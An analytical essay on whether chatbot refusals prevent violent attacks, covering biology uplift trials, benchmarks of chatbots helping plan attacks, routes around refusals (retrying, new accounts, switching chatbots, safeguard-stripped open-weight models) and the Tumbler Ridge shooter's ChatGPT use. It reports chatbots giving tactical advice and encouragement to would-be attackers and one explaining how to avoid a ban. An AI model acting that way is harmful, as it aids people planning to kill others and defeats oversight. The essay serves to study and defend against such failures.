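The third premise of the substitution argument is that search engines, manuals and forums would help a refused user as much as the chatbot's answer would have. To get the same help from them, he has to find the information, decide whether to trust it, understand it and carry it out.

Repairing a washing machine involves the same steps. The manufacturer's manual is online, and so are forum threads with conflicting explanations of why the machine won't drain. The owner has to find the pages for her model, decide which explanation is right, understand the terms, and remove a part without breaking a clip that the manual doesn't mention. A search engine mainly helps her find the pages. A chatbot can also choose between the explanations, put one in plainer words, and respond when she writes that her machine doesn't look like the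 diagram. An experienced repairer doesn't need this extra help, because the manual is enough.

So search engines, manuals and forums can be as helpful as a chatbot for one person but not for another who asks the same question. They are most likely to be as helpful when the task needs a single fact, or when the person already knows how to use the information.

### Written instructions and practical skill

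*Beyond the Internet* (Kenney, 2010) challenged the view, then common, that the internet could train terrorists without camps or practice. It did so by distinguishing *techne*, which is abstract technical knowledge, from *mētis*, which is practical know-how gained from experience. A learner driver can memorise the handbook and still stall at the first junction, because the handbook contains the techne of driving but very little of the mētis.

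This distinction supports the substitution argument in some cases. If an attack needs only techne, a manual may provide it about as well as a chatbot. If the attack needs a lot of mētis, perhaps neither can provide it, and a refusal withholds little. A chatbot should add most for a beginner who gets stuck on something the instructions leave out and can describe the problem in words or send a photograph. An experienced friend could give the same help, but a manual couldn't.

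People disagree about how much know-how a chatbot can pass on like this. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), scientists at SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological threats, draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory work to warn that their profession risks relying too heavily on attackers' inexperience. ("Tacit knowledge" is the usual modern term for something close to mētis.) Their argument concerns biology, where the worry is about people who have never worked in a laboratory. Most people who plan a shooting or a stabbing face a much smaller practical barrier, or none.

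### What terrorists learned online before chatbots

*Terrorist Use of the Internet by the Numbers* (Gill, Corner and colleagues, 2017) has the best figures on attackers' use of the older sources. It draws on press reports, court papers and other public records on 223 people who committed terrorist offences in Britain between 1990 and 2014. Nearly all of them were convicted, and the rest died carrying out an attack.

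Fifty-four percent had used the internet to learn about some aspect of what they intended to do, as had 76% in cases since 2012. Thirty-two percent had used online resources to prepare for an attack, but only one in ten had used them to overcome a particular hurdle in planning.

These shares are probably too low. News stories rarely mention what an offender didn't do, so the researchers treated missing information as a "no". Half of the convictions were also for supporting terrorism in other ways, such as raising money, and those offenders could not have met a hurdle in planning an attack. Among people who did plan attacks, the share was nearer one in five. Even so, defenders of the substitution argument can fairly point out that many terrorists found what they wanted without a chatbot.

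Finding instructions did not always mean being able to use them. Gill and colleagues describe two men who researched bomb-making and bought some of their components online in 2007. Their car bombs in London failed to explode. When they then drove a burning car into Glasgow Airport, the only person who died was one of the attackers. One of the men was an engineer, but the instructions they had found didn't help them fix what went wrong. A chatbot might have spotted the problem or made it worse.

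Online learning was also much more common in some kinds of plot than in others. Plotters who used or planned to use a bomb had more than three times the odds of having learned online as other plotters. The odds were 4.5 times as high for those who chose government targets rather than civilians. People who committed arson or unarmed assaults were less likely to have learned online. The paper is inconsistent about lone attackers. Its abstract links online learning to membership of a cell, but the results and discussion report that people acting alone had 2.6 times the odds of having learned online. The second version fits Gill and colleagues' preferred explanation, that people go online for help their surroundings don't provide.

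An earlier study by Gill and Corner, which the same paper summarises, found that lone terrorists in the United States were less likely than those elsewhere to learn from online sources. They suggested that Americans can get guns more easily and so have less to look up, but this is a guess. Armed assaults in the British data were also associated with more online learning, so the need for information isn't confined to bombs.

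The earlier study also found that lone terrorists increasingly used the internet, which changed how they learned but did not cause any growth in their numbers. This is close to what the substitution argument predicts for a new source of information, and it's a reason to be careful about assuming that chatbots will produce more attackers. But attacks can become more or less deadly even if the number of attackers stays level.

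Many of these terrorists also had other people to ask. In Britain, 83% of the offenders belonged to a cell, and those who learned online were more likely to have met fellow extremists in person. For someone in a cell, another member may be a better substitute for a chatbot than any website, but a teenager who has told nobody about his plan has only the websites.

### How an uplift trial works

None of this compares the internet directly with a chatbot. Researchers make that comparison by measuring uplift, which is how much an AI model improves a person's performance over a stated baseline. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that the baseline is usually the internet because it is the alternative people can reach most easily.

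In a trial, researchers randomly assign volunteers of similar ability to two groups, so that neither gets more talented or hard-working people except by luck. Both groups attempt the same task, one with only the internet and the other with the internet and a chatbot. Ideally, the people scoring the work don't know which group produced it. If the internet group averages 20 points and the chatbot group 30, the uplift is ten points, or 1.5 times. Both figures matter, because going from one success in a thousand to three is a threefold uplift, but almost everyone still fails.

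The internet group represents a user who turns to ordinary searching after a refusal. If the third premise holds for that task, the two groups should do equally well. A small trial that finds no significant difference doesn't prove that they do, since it may have had too few volunteers to detect one.

The volunteers in uplift trials are also paid and supervised, and they have no plans to kill anyone. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) suggests asking what the researchers in an AI safety evaluation measured and which claims that supports. An uplift trial measures how well people do a task if they keep at it, not how many would have lost interest without the chatbot.

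Nearly all the published trials concern biology, because AI companies worry most about weapons that could kill very large numbers of people. A biological attack is very different from a school shooting, but these trials are almost the only controlled evidence on whether a chatbot is more useful than a search engine to someone attempting something harmful and difficult.

### Trials of written work

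The two best-known early studies, both published in 2024, found that chatbots made no statistically significant difference. RAND, a research institute, had 36 people of varying expertise plan a biological attack on paper, some with the internet alone and some with one of two chatbots as well. Plans made with one chatbot were slightly better than those made with the internet alone, and plans made with the other were slightly worse. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. With access to its GPT-4 model, the biologists' answers scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale, and the students' answers scored 0.25 points higher.

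RAND's volunteers used the public versions of the chatbots, which sometimes refused. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how much an unrestricted answer would have helped, and an opponent of the substitution argument could even read them as a sign that the refusals worked. OpenAI avoided this problem by using a research version that refused less.

Anthropic found much larger effects in 2025. It gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, and others also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans. Anthropic's report on its Claude 4 models says the internet group averaged 25% of the available points, users of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and users of Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, about 2.5 times the internet group's score.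 Anthropic had decided beforehand that an increase of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that five times would add significantly to it. Anthropic judged Opus 4 close enough to the limit to release it with stronger protections as a precaution.

The groups were small, and the published averages are uncertain by 11 to 13 points either way, but the gap between the internet group and the Opus 4 group is too wide to dismiss easily. Anthropic presents this result as an update to the earlier null result, because models had improved so much between late 2023 and mid-2025. However, every participant made at least one critical error, so neither a plan that scored 63% nor one that scored 25% would have produced a weapon. Anthropic calls written trials much weaker than a real-world test, since real attackers also need materials, practical skill and persistence.

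Another experiment tested novices on questions and computing tasks instead of plans. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with access to AI models had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly (95% range 2.63 to 6.87) compared with novices who had the internet alone. Accuracy was just over 17% with AI and about 5% without it. On the one long written task, the two groups did about equally well.

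By 2026 Anthropic was testing people with far more training. It gave biologists with doctorates, but no background in weapons, 16 hours to write a laboratory procedure. Graders checked each procedure for 18 errors, any of which would make it fail. According to Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, the 12 biologists who used that model made 4.3 of these errors on average, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than the six who had only the internet. Nobody produced a complete procedure, and the best attempt contained two of the 18 errors.

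### Trials in the laboratory

Written trials can't show whether people can carry out what they have planned. In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot with eight participants, some of whom had Claude while the others had only the internet. Anthropic found no uplift, because everyone did surprisingly well at the fairly basic tasks. A later pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), compared people who had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet with people who had only the internet. It was also too small to be conclusive.

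*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test so far, which took place in the summer of 2025 at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks they worked on five tasks that together resemble part of a virologist's work, with no instruction beyond safety training and a short course on using AI. Seventy-six could use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

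Almost nobody finished the three core tasks. Four people in the chatbot group succeeded, compared with five in the internet group. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 40% and 19%, respectively. With so few successes, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so this result can't establish that the internet was just as helpful.

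Other measures lean towards a modest uplift. The chatbot group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and got further through 21 of the 22 steps tracked. On one task, growing cells, it succeeded about six days sooner on average. When the researchers combined all the tasks after the trial, their best estimate was that chatbots made success 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. Chatbots may therefore have hindered people slightly or helped them substantially, but they probably didn't provide the fivefold uplift that Anthropic had treated as clearly dangerous in its written trial.

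| Trial | What it measured | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4 | Average score for a written plan | 25% | 42% |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Average score for a written plan | 25% | 63% |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | Accuracy on computer-based tasks | about 5% | over 17% |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | Average score on a long written task | 58% | 53% |
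| Hong and colleagues | Share who succeeded at growing cells | 55% | 69% |
| Hong and colleagues | Share who finished all three core tasks | 7% | 5% |

Between the second week and the eighth, volunteers without chatbots became more convinced that a chatbot would have helped them, while those with one became less convinced that it was helping. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Watching someone do a manual task may well teach it better than reading about it. Volunteers who used chatbots heavily did no better at growing cells than those who used them little.

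Kenney's distinction seems to explain why chatbots helped with paperwork and much less with handiwork, but the participants' records complicate that explanation. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) worked with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND to reconstruct what the chatbot group did on one task, which began with a choice of materials that a computer could make. The original analysis counted 56 people as choosing correctly, of whom only 12 succeeded, which looked like a failure of practical skill. The participants' notebooks showed that just 29 had used suitable materials and a suitable method. Twelve successes out of 29 is a rate of 41%, about twice the apparent rate.

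Much of the failure therefore happened before anyone needed practical skill, and Rodriguez and colleagues attribute part of it to wrong advice from the chatbots. But the 29 may have been the most able participants, so the others wouldn't necessarily have succeeded at the same rate with better advice. Still, bad advice from 2025 models is a more temporary obstacle than a lack of practical skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the most serious mistakes.

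The internet group was also more restricted than most internet users. Its members could read forums but could not post questions, or message or email anyone for help. A real attacker can ask strangers, though he may wait days for a reply and has to worry about who is reading. These restrictions would make the trial overstate a chatbot's advantage over the internet as a whole.

### How far the models have moved on

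Participants in the Active Site trial mainly used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, with GPT-5 available only for the last two weeks. As of December 2026, these models are several generations old. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58% in September 2026 on a set of virology questions where human experts average about 22%. High scores on tests like this did not predict success in the laboratory in 2025, so they don't show how much a novice would gain now, but they are a reason not to treat the 2025 results as an upper limit.

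Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.1 describes an exercise in which five biologists, each working with an AI specialist, planned how to protect a crop from an imaginary disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant disease specialists from those of general biologists. Seven of nine participants said they could not have done the task without the model. There seems to have been no internet-only group to check their claim against, and the Active Site volunteers were poor judges of how much a chatbot would help them.

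According to the same report, Mythos 5.1 still makes errors of scale and presents guesses as facts. Users who know enough to challenge it tend to catch these mistakes, while other users carry them forward. For an untrained attacker, a confident wrong answer could be worse than a checked manual. In the earlier tests of Mythos Preview, several experts thought the model helped users most in the subjects they knew least, but one pointed out that people are also worst at noticing errors in those subjects.

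Most of the evidence on recent models comes from the company that sells them. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI companies, lists a trial for Anthropic and none for the other six, apparently not counting OpenAI's older study. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, broadly agrees with Anthropic that the model cannot replace the rare experts needed to create new chemical or biological weapons. But it objects that Anthropic relied on the subjective ratings of a few people, perhaps fewer than ten, and disclosed no independent check. It also notes that Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with *known* chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic, at least, therefore no longer acts as if a search engine were just as useful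 for these weapons.

### The trial that nobody has published

No published controlled trial appears to have tested whether chatbots help people plan shootings, stabbings, vehicle attacks or conventional bombings better than the internet does. Reporters and investigators have posed as attackers and recorded which chatbots helped, but they had no internet-only group for comparison, so their tests don't show how much that help adds to what people could find online.

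Such a trial would be hard to run. Few ethics committees would let researchers ask students to plan a massacre, and a detailed marking scheme for the plans would be dangerous to publish. Researchers could instead use a harmless task that needs similar abilities, such as organising a complicated event in an unfamiliar town or repairing an unfamiliar machine. They would learn how much chatbots help with planning and troubleshooting in general, but not how someone in a violent crisis would use that help.

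Until someone does this, the biology trials give a rough idea of where to expect uplift. Anthropic's 2024 pilot was easy enough that nearly all eight participants did well, which left little room for a chatbot to help. Active Site's core tasks were so hard that hardly anyone finished them with or without AI. The clearest sign of a benefit in the laboratory came from growing cells, where slightly more than half of the internet group succeeded and extra help could make a difference. These are only three results, and the cell result narrowly missed statistical significance in the trial's main analysis. But it makes sense that help would matter most when a task is difficult for the person attempting it and still within reach. As models improve, tasks that used to be out of reach should move into that range.

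Many conventional attacks belong at the easy end. Someone who already has a weapon and knows the place, like most of the shooters in the FBI's study, may need almost no further information. If he needs a single public fact, such as when a place opens, he can find it with a search engine in seconds. For such requests the third premise is probably true or very close to it, and withholding the information would achieve little.

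A chatbot can help more than a search engine with a plan whose parts depend on one another. The facts may all be public but scattered over dozens of pages, some of them wrong. A chatbot can collect them, discard what doesn't apply and fit the rest to one person's money, time and abilities. A well-organised adult could do much of this with a search engine over a free weekend, but a disorganised 17-year-old might never manage it.

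Building a device is probably where a chatbot could add the most to what other sources offer, because the device has to work and a beginner may not know why it doesn't. Gill and colleagues found that bomb plotters were especially likely to have gone online to learn, which suggests that they needed information more than other plotters did. A manual can't answer questions about what went wrong. People on a forum might, but slowly and where others could see the exchange. A chatbot that didn't refuse could answer immediately, as often as the attacker asked. Its answers might be wrong, but evidence from 2026 suggests that such errors are becoming a less reliable protection.

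Even a small improvement in planning could matter more for these attacks than for biological ones. A single fatal error may make a biological plan fail completely, whereas the harm from a shooting can rise gradually with the quality of the plan. But the weapon's power, the number of people present and the speed of the police may matter so much that better planning makes little difference to the death toll. Nobody has measured which is closer to the truth.

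Search engines are also becoming more like chatbots. Active Site had to block the AI-written summaries that search engines now display above their results, because its internet group would otherwise have used AI unintentionally. A user who turns to a search engine after a chatbot refuses may now get one of these summaries, which provides some of the synthesis that a list of links doesn't.

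## How easily a refused user finds a chatbot that answers

The closest substitute for a chatbot is another chatbot. If ChatGPT refuses a question, the user can paste it into Gemini or Claude, which takes none of the skill needed to search forums or follow a manual. The fourth premise of the substitution argument, that switching takes almost no effort, is therefore most likely to be true when the user switches to another chatbot.

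Switching between the well-known chatbots generally takes little time, effort or skill and carries little risk. Nearly everyone can name a second one, most have a free version, and opening an account takes a minute or two. Someone who wants the strongest models may have to pay, which ties the account to a bank card. Running a model privately takes suitable hardware and some technical skill.

A user who switches also loses his conversation history, so someone who has spent months telling one chatbot about his grievances has to explain them again to the next. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), an interview study about refusals in mental health conversations, found that users and mental health professionals cared a lot about continuity of support. Still, one participant moved to Gemini after ChatGPT refused.

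A refused user who tries other chatbots also risks being noticed. Meta told reporters that it contacted police more than 800 times in 2025 about possible school attacks, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*. Meta also owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, so we can't tell from this figure how often a chatbot conversation was the reason. The risk deters a user from switching only if he thinks about it, but he may be caught even if he doesn't.

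### A new account in a minute

A refused user can sometimes get answers from the same chatbot by opening a new account. On 14 April 2026 Mark Follman, a reporter who has investigated mass shootings for 14 years, tested ChatGPT for Mother Jones by posing as someone preparing an attack. He came close to saying that he planned to murder people, but never said so outright. On his first account, ChatGPT soon stopped helping and gave only safety advice when he persisted. He opened a second account in about 60 seconds. There, ChatGPT gave him tactical advice and encouragement for much of a 20-minute conversation before it mostly went back to refusing.

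Follman couldn't tell why the second attempt went differently. It may have been luck, because chatbots generate their replies partly at random. If a chatbot refuses a line of questions nine times out of ten, someone who tries it in ten separate conversations has about a 65% chance of getting at least one answer. A safeguard that usually stops people who ask once is therefore a weak obstacle to people who keep asking.

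A threat assessor who read the whole conversation called the safeguards sporadic at best and thought they wouldn't stop a troubled person from planning violence. OpenAI told Follman that it had zero tolerance for such use and had already strengthened its safeguards, but it declined to answer his questions about the test. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

### How far chatbots differ

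CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate compared the products that a refused user would probably try next. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that they tested ten chatbots on 18 scenarios in November and December 2025, posing as 13-year-old boys. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* says each conversation began with two messages that hinted at violence, followed by two requests for help. The researchers ran each scenario twice on each chatbot and collected 720 replies, or 72 per chatbot.

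On average, the chatbots gave usable help in about three-quarters of replies and discouraged the user in 12%, but the products varied widely. Claude refused in 49 of its 72 replies, and Snapchat's My AI also refused more than half the time. ChatGPT helped in 61% of cases, and two other products helped in 97% and 100%, according to Security Management. Claude discouraged violence in 76% of its replies, more often than it refused, so it must have argued against violence in a few replies without withholding help. For the other nine chatbots together, the discouragement rate works out to only about 5%.

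These figures imply that someone refused by Claude who picked one of the other nine at random had about an 80% chance of getting help with a typical request. That is close to what would make the fourth premise true.

It probably overstates a refused user's chances of getting anything important, though. Some of the requests were for things any search engine provides, such as a map of a school or a place to buy a knife. If chatbots refused the more dangerous requests more often, a request that one chatbot has refused is more likely than average to be refused by the next. Gizmodo also called the test limited in scope and statistical rigour.

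The companies mostly replied that the results were out of date. Google said the researchers had tested an older model that no longer ran Gemini. OpenAI called the methods "flawed and misleading" and said it had since improved how ChatGPT detects and refuses violent requests. Meta and Microsoft said they had made fixes, while Character.AI pointed to the disclaimers on its service. The objection about dates is fair, and by December 2026 the exact percentages are mainly of historical interest. But Follman's experience the following April suggests ChatGPT, at least, was still unreliable after the first round of improvements.

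### A stricter definition of help

Tech Against Terrorism used a stricter standard in its July 2026 benchmark, counting a response as uplift only if it went beyond what an ordinary web search would return. In *Guardrails Under Test*, its director, Hadley (2026), explains that software ran searches equivalent to each prompt and gathered what a competent person could have found in a similar time. The organisation then graded the difference between the chatbot's response and the search results. This method compares two sets of information but doesn't measure whether a real person could have understood or used either one, as an uplift trial would.

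Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, about 90 for each. Its press release announcing the results, *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), reports that 57% were full refusals and about a third gave usable uplift. Fifteen percent opened with a refusal and then supplied the content anyway. Counting those as refusals would make the models look much safer than they were.

If 43% of the responses were not full refusals and about a third of all responses gave uplift, then roughly three-quarters of those that were not full refusals contained more than a search would have found. This counts against the third premise, because search engines seem worse than a willing chatbot for many of these requests. The results also support the fourth premise, because willing chatbots were easy to find. On explosives and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, 15 of the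 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond public sources.

Refusals in the benchmark also depended heavily on the subject. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about knives or getting firearms. That pattern roughly matches how much technical help each kind of attack requires. The models complied with about two-thirds of requests about keeping an operation secret and about some kinds of planning, which is harder to defend.

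Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, followed closely by the Chinese company MiniMax. Only four of the 27 models were closed, meaning users can reach them only through the developer, so the overall averages don't describe the options of someone who just downloads another popular app.

### Single prompts and months of use

The testers put each question to a model once and accepted the reply. Hadley therefore regards every figure as a lower bound, since an ordinary user who gets a refusal will push back within minutes. That is reasonable for what a persistent user could get out of these models, but a particular attacker may get less. Professional testers know which questions to ask and can tell a good answer from a bad one, whereas a confused teenager may ask for the wrong thing or believe a useless answer.

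Over months of use, a user with hundreds of conversations has hundreds of chances to get an answer the chatbot should have refused, and he can spread a plan over questions that look harmless one at a time. He also gives the company much more to notice. In the CNN test, the warning signs came two messages before the request. A real attacker might reveal his intentions in March and ask for a map in June. Whether the chatbot connects the two depends on how much of its past conversations it can use.

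Safeguards on all the leading chatbots can also fail against someone who sets out to defeat them. Within 12 hours, investigators from the Government Accountability Office, a watchdog for the US Congress, got four leading chatbots to help plan attacks, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). The investigators checked the results with a bomb squad commander, among others. All four companies told the agency that they had since strengthened their systems.

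The only published figure here for how long such an effort might take is twelve hours, which is an upper limit. That is a day's work for a trained investigator. An attacker who has been planning for weeks could also find the time, but he might not know where to begin, and if he used his own account, he would leave the company a record of his attempts.

### Open-weight models

Even if every commercial chatbot refused, users could still run open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far these trail the best closed models. For each open-weight model, it finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high on an index combining several tests of ability. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American one, Amazon's Ergo,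 was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the usual gap at about four months.

A three-month gap protects people only from attacks that require abilities models gained in the last three months. That could matter for biological weapons or hacking, where the newest abilities are the most worrying and defenders can use the delay. Planning a shooting or a vehicle attack doesn't require such recent abilities, and open-weight models have long been able to help with it. An open-weight model that matches the best closed model of September 2026 is far more capable than the ChatGPT that the Las Vegas attacker used before January 2025.

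A capable model may still refuse. Falcon3's high ranking shows that an open-weight model can refuse reliably as its developer released it. However, people can remove the safeguards from open-weight models and share the altered versions. Tech Against Terrorism included two altered versions in its benchmark, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Removing the safeguards can damage a model's other abilities, so an altered version may be a somewhat worse substitute than the original.

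A refused user looking for another model usually has to give up easy access, high capability or complete privacy. Hadley notes that Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), is too large for anyone's home equipment. A user can reach such a model through a hosting company, but that company can keep records and close his account. Smaller models run on an ordinary computer, where nobody monitors their use, but they are less capable and take some effort to set up. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who identify cassava diseases with a model that works on a phone without a signal, although such a specialised tool does far less than a general chatbot.

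Hadley expects size to stop being a barrier as soon as somebody hosts an altered model in a permissive country and lets anyone open an account. He is right that size was never meant as a safeguard. But for now, the trade-off probably hinders people whose plans are complicated enough to need a very strong model. It does little to prevent simple attacks, because a modest model is enough for those.

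### What ordinary users do after a refusal

Whether small obstacles like these stop people depends on what users do after a refusal, and there is little evidence about that. No published study seems to have followed users from one company's chatbot to another's. Researchers mostly see what users do next in the same service.

*RAW* (2026) classified users' reactions to refusals in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that people agreed to share. It compared them with users' reactions in similar conversations where the chatbot did not refuse.

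| User's next move | After a refusal | Without a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Retries or rewords the request | 58% | 83% |
| Escalates or tries to get round the safeguards | 20% | 7% |
| Changes the subject | 10% | 8% |
| Complains | 8% | 1% |
| Anything else | 4% | 2% |

The table's first two rows together suggest that nearly four in five refused users retried or reworded their requests. Users who got an answer did so even more often, presumably because people keep adjusting their requests until they like the result. The clearer effect of a refusal is that more users complain or try to force an answer. The categories add up to 100% without one for leaving, so the table seems to cover only users who sent another message, and to omit anyone who gave up or opened a rival chatbot.

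*The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) found less persistence among people using chatbots to write stories. When a chatbot refused a sensitive request, 17% of the prompts that followed repeated the same text, compared with 8% after other replies. About 36% of these repeats got an answer. Users who sent something different may have rewritten the request or dropped it.

Some people interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* were upset by a refusal at first but came to accept it, while others abandoned the chatbot. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) asked American volunteers to judge refusals while playing either an innocent or a malicious user. It found that the form of the refusal shaped their opinion of it more than anything else, and that they preferred partial help. The volunteers only judged replies written in advance, so nobody knows whether a better-liked refusal would have made them less likely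 to look elsewhere.

Someone planning an attack has stronger reasons to persist than people writing fiction or asking for comfort, but may also be more careful about where he asks. Researchers could at least measure switching for harmless requests by recording volunteers' browsing for a month and counting how often a refusal in one chatbot led to the same question in another. The result would be a rough lower limit on how often people with a stronger motive switch.

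### One company's refusal and a common standard

An invented example shows how much persistence matters. Suppose one of ten equally popular chatbots has just refused a user, who then tries some of the other nine at random. The table gives his chance of finding one that answers.

| How many of the other nine answer | He tries one more | He tries two more | He tries all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
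| 7 | 78% | 97% | 100% |
| 5 | 56% | 83% | 100% |
| 3 | 33% | 58% | 100% |
| 1 | 11% | 22% | 100% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A user who will try all nine chatbots will get an answer unless every company refuses. If he will try only one more, each company that starts refusing lowers his chance of getting an answer by the same amount, no matter how many already refuse. If he will try two more, the later companies to start refusing lower his chance more than the earlier ones. The effect of one company's refusals therefore depends on how persistent its users are and how many of its competitors also refuse.

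Most real users would try the best-known chatbots first rather than choose at random, so a shared policy among the three or four largest companies would affect casual users more than the table suggests. But someone who had read the news coverage of the comparative tests would know which products to skip.

Most companies seem able to make their chatbots refuse more strictly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate argues that the safeguards exist and that "most companies are choosing not to use them". Its own test gives one good reason to believe this. Gizmodo describes Snapchat's My AI as just a wrapper around ChatGPT, yet My AI refused most requests in the test while ChatGPT helped with most. Snapchat apparently made a far more cautious product with much the same technology, although it may have done so partly by refusing more innocent questions too.

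No common standard for terrorism exists yet. Hadley points out that the US government's pre-release testing agreements with AI companies cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but that there appear to be no plans to test systematically how models respond to requests for help with a terrorist attack. He wants developers to treat terrorism as its own category and publish tests built by people who know the subject. He also wants companies that release open-weight models to try removing their own safeguards first and report what happened. Companies that host such models, he says, should check on customers who run altered versions at scale.

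Hadley would score a model's willingness to help separately from how much its help adds. This is probably the proposal's most important detail. If a standard counted only refusals, a company could meet it by refusing harmless questions or by opening every dangerous answer with a warning.

A common standard would also make it harder for legitimate users to get around wrongful refusals. At present, a novelist or security researcher whom one chatbot wrongly refuses can go to another, just as an attacker can. If every company refused the same requests, a mistake in the standard would affect everyone, and only people able to run a model themselves could easily get around it. Companies could reduce this problem by agreeing on a minimum standard that covers only the requests that are both most dangerous and hardest to satisfy elsewhere, and leaving the rest to each company's judgement.

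A minimum standard for refusals would bind only the companies that accepted it, and it wouldn't affect models people have already downloaded. It would do little to stop an attacker who can set up one of those models, but a 17-year-old who would only have tried the next app on his phone would be refused again.

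## What the chat records of real attackers show

Lawyers, prosecutors and reporters have made parts of several attackers' chatbot conversations public. In one case, the published conversations include evidence that a user turned to a competing chatbot after being refused. For each attack, we can ask what kind of help the attacker wanted, what the chatbot refused or gave, where else the attacker turned, what the attacker already had, and what would have happened without the chatbot, though nobody can answer the last question with certainty.

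### Tumbler Ridge: the ban and the second account

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old woman in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. She had taken two guns from her home, according to The New York Times (2026). Another 27 people were injured, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

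OpenAI had known about her for eight months. O'Leary (2026), a vice-president of the company, explained in a letter to the Canadian government that an automated system had flagged her account for human reviewers. They saw a breach of the company's rules but no "credible and imminent planning", so OpenAI closed the account in June 2025 and did not contact the police. She then opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public, although it has software meant to recognise banned users who return.

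A Canadian law enforcement source told Mother Jones that the ban looked like the company's attempt to limit its own risk by cutting ties with her and letting her use some other chatbot. After the ban, she first went back to ChatGPT.

### What ChatGPT refused and what it gave her

In September 2026, Mark Follman, the Mother Jones reporter who had posed as an attacker that April, gave the first detailed public account of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. He said he had reviewed "significant portions" of her chat history and spoken to several people who knew about the matter (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*). *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that he did not disclose his sources and that OpenAI did not respond to repeated requests for comment.

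According to Follman, she told ChatGPT that her first account had been banned, and it explained what had triggered the ban and how to avoid another. ChatGPT sometimes refused her violent requests, but she got past some of these refusals by trying again. Its help included discussing tactics for mass shootings and estimating casualties. The two accounts also contained conversations about firearms and explosives, long fantasies about mass killing, and talk of becoming notorious.

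A second Mother Jones investigation reported in November that ChatGPT had helped her make weapons, according to Armed with Reason (2026), in *GVPanorama*, a newsletter that campaigns against gun violence. This could have been the most important help she got or had no effect on the attack, depending on whether she used anything she had made. A coroner's inquest will examine how she acquired her weapons, the role of AI, and the mental health services available in remote areas, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026).

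### OpenAI's account and the plaintiffs' account

OpenAI gave its own version in a court filing that became public in early December 2026. Victims and their families had filed seven lawsuits in April and 30 more in September, and British Columbia's government had also sued. OpenAI asked the courts to dismiss the cases, mainly arguing that it had no legal duty to warn anyone.

According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said in that filing that ChatGPT had refused more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. OpenAI also said that after a run of partial answers, she wrote that she disliked the updates and would use another AI model. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%, according to the filing.

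Mekelburg (2026), in *OpenAI Says Teen School Shooter Used Grok, Other AI Chatbots*, reports from the filing that in October 2025 the shooter asked ChatGPT to compile everything it remembered about her so that she could give it to another model. At some point she also told ChatGPT that "grok would've done it", referring to the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. She explained that she had run out of messages on Grok and had come to ChatGPT to continue, but that ChatGPT had refused. OpenAI says she was using Grok to avoid its safety features.

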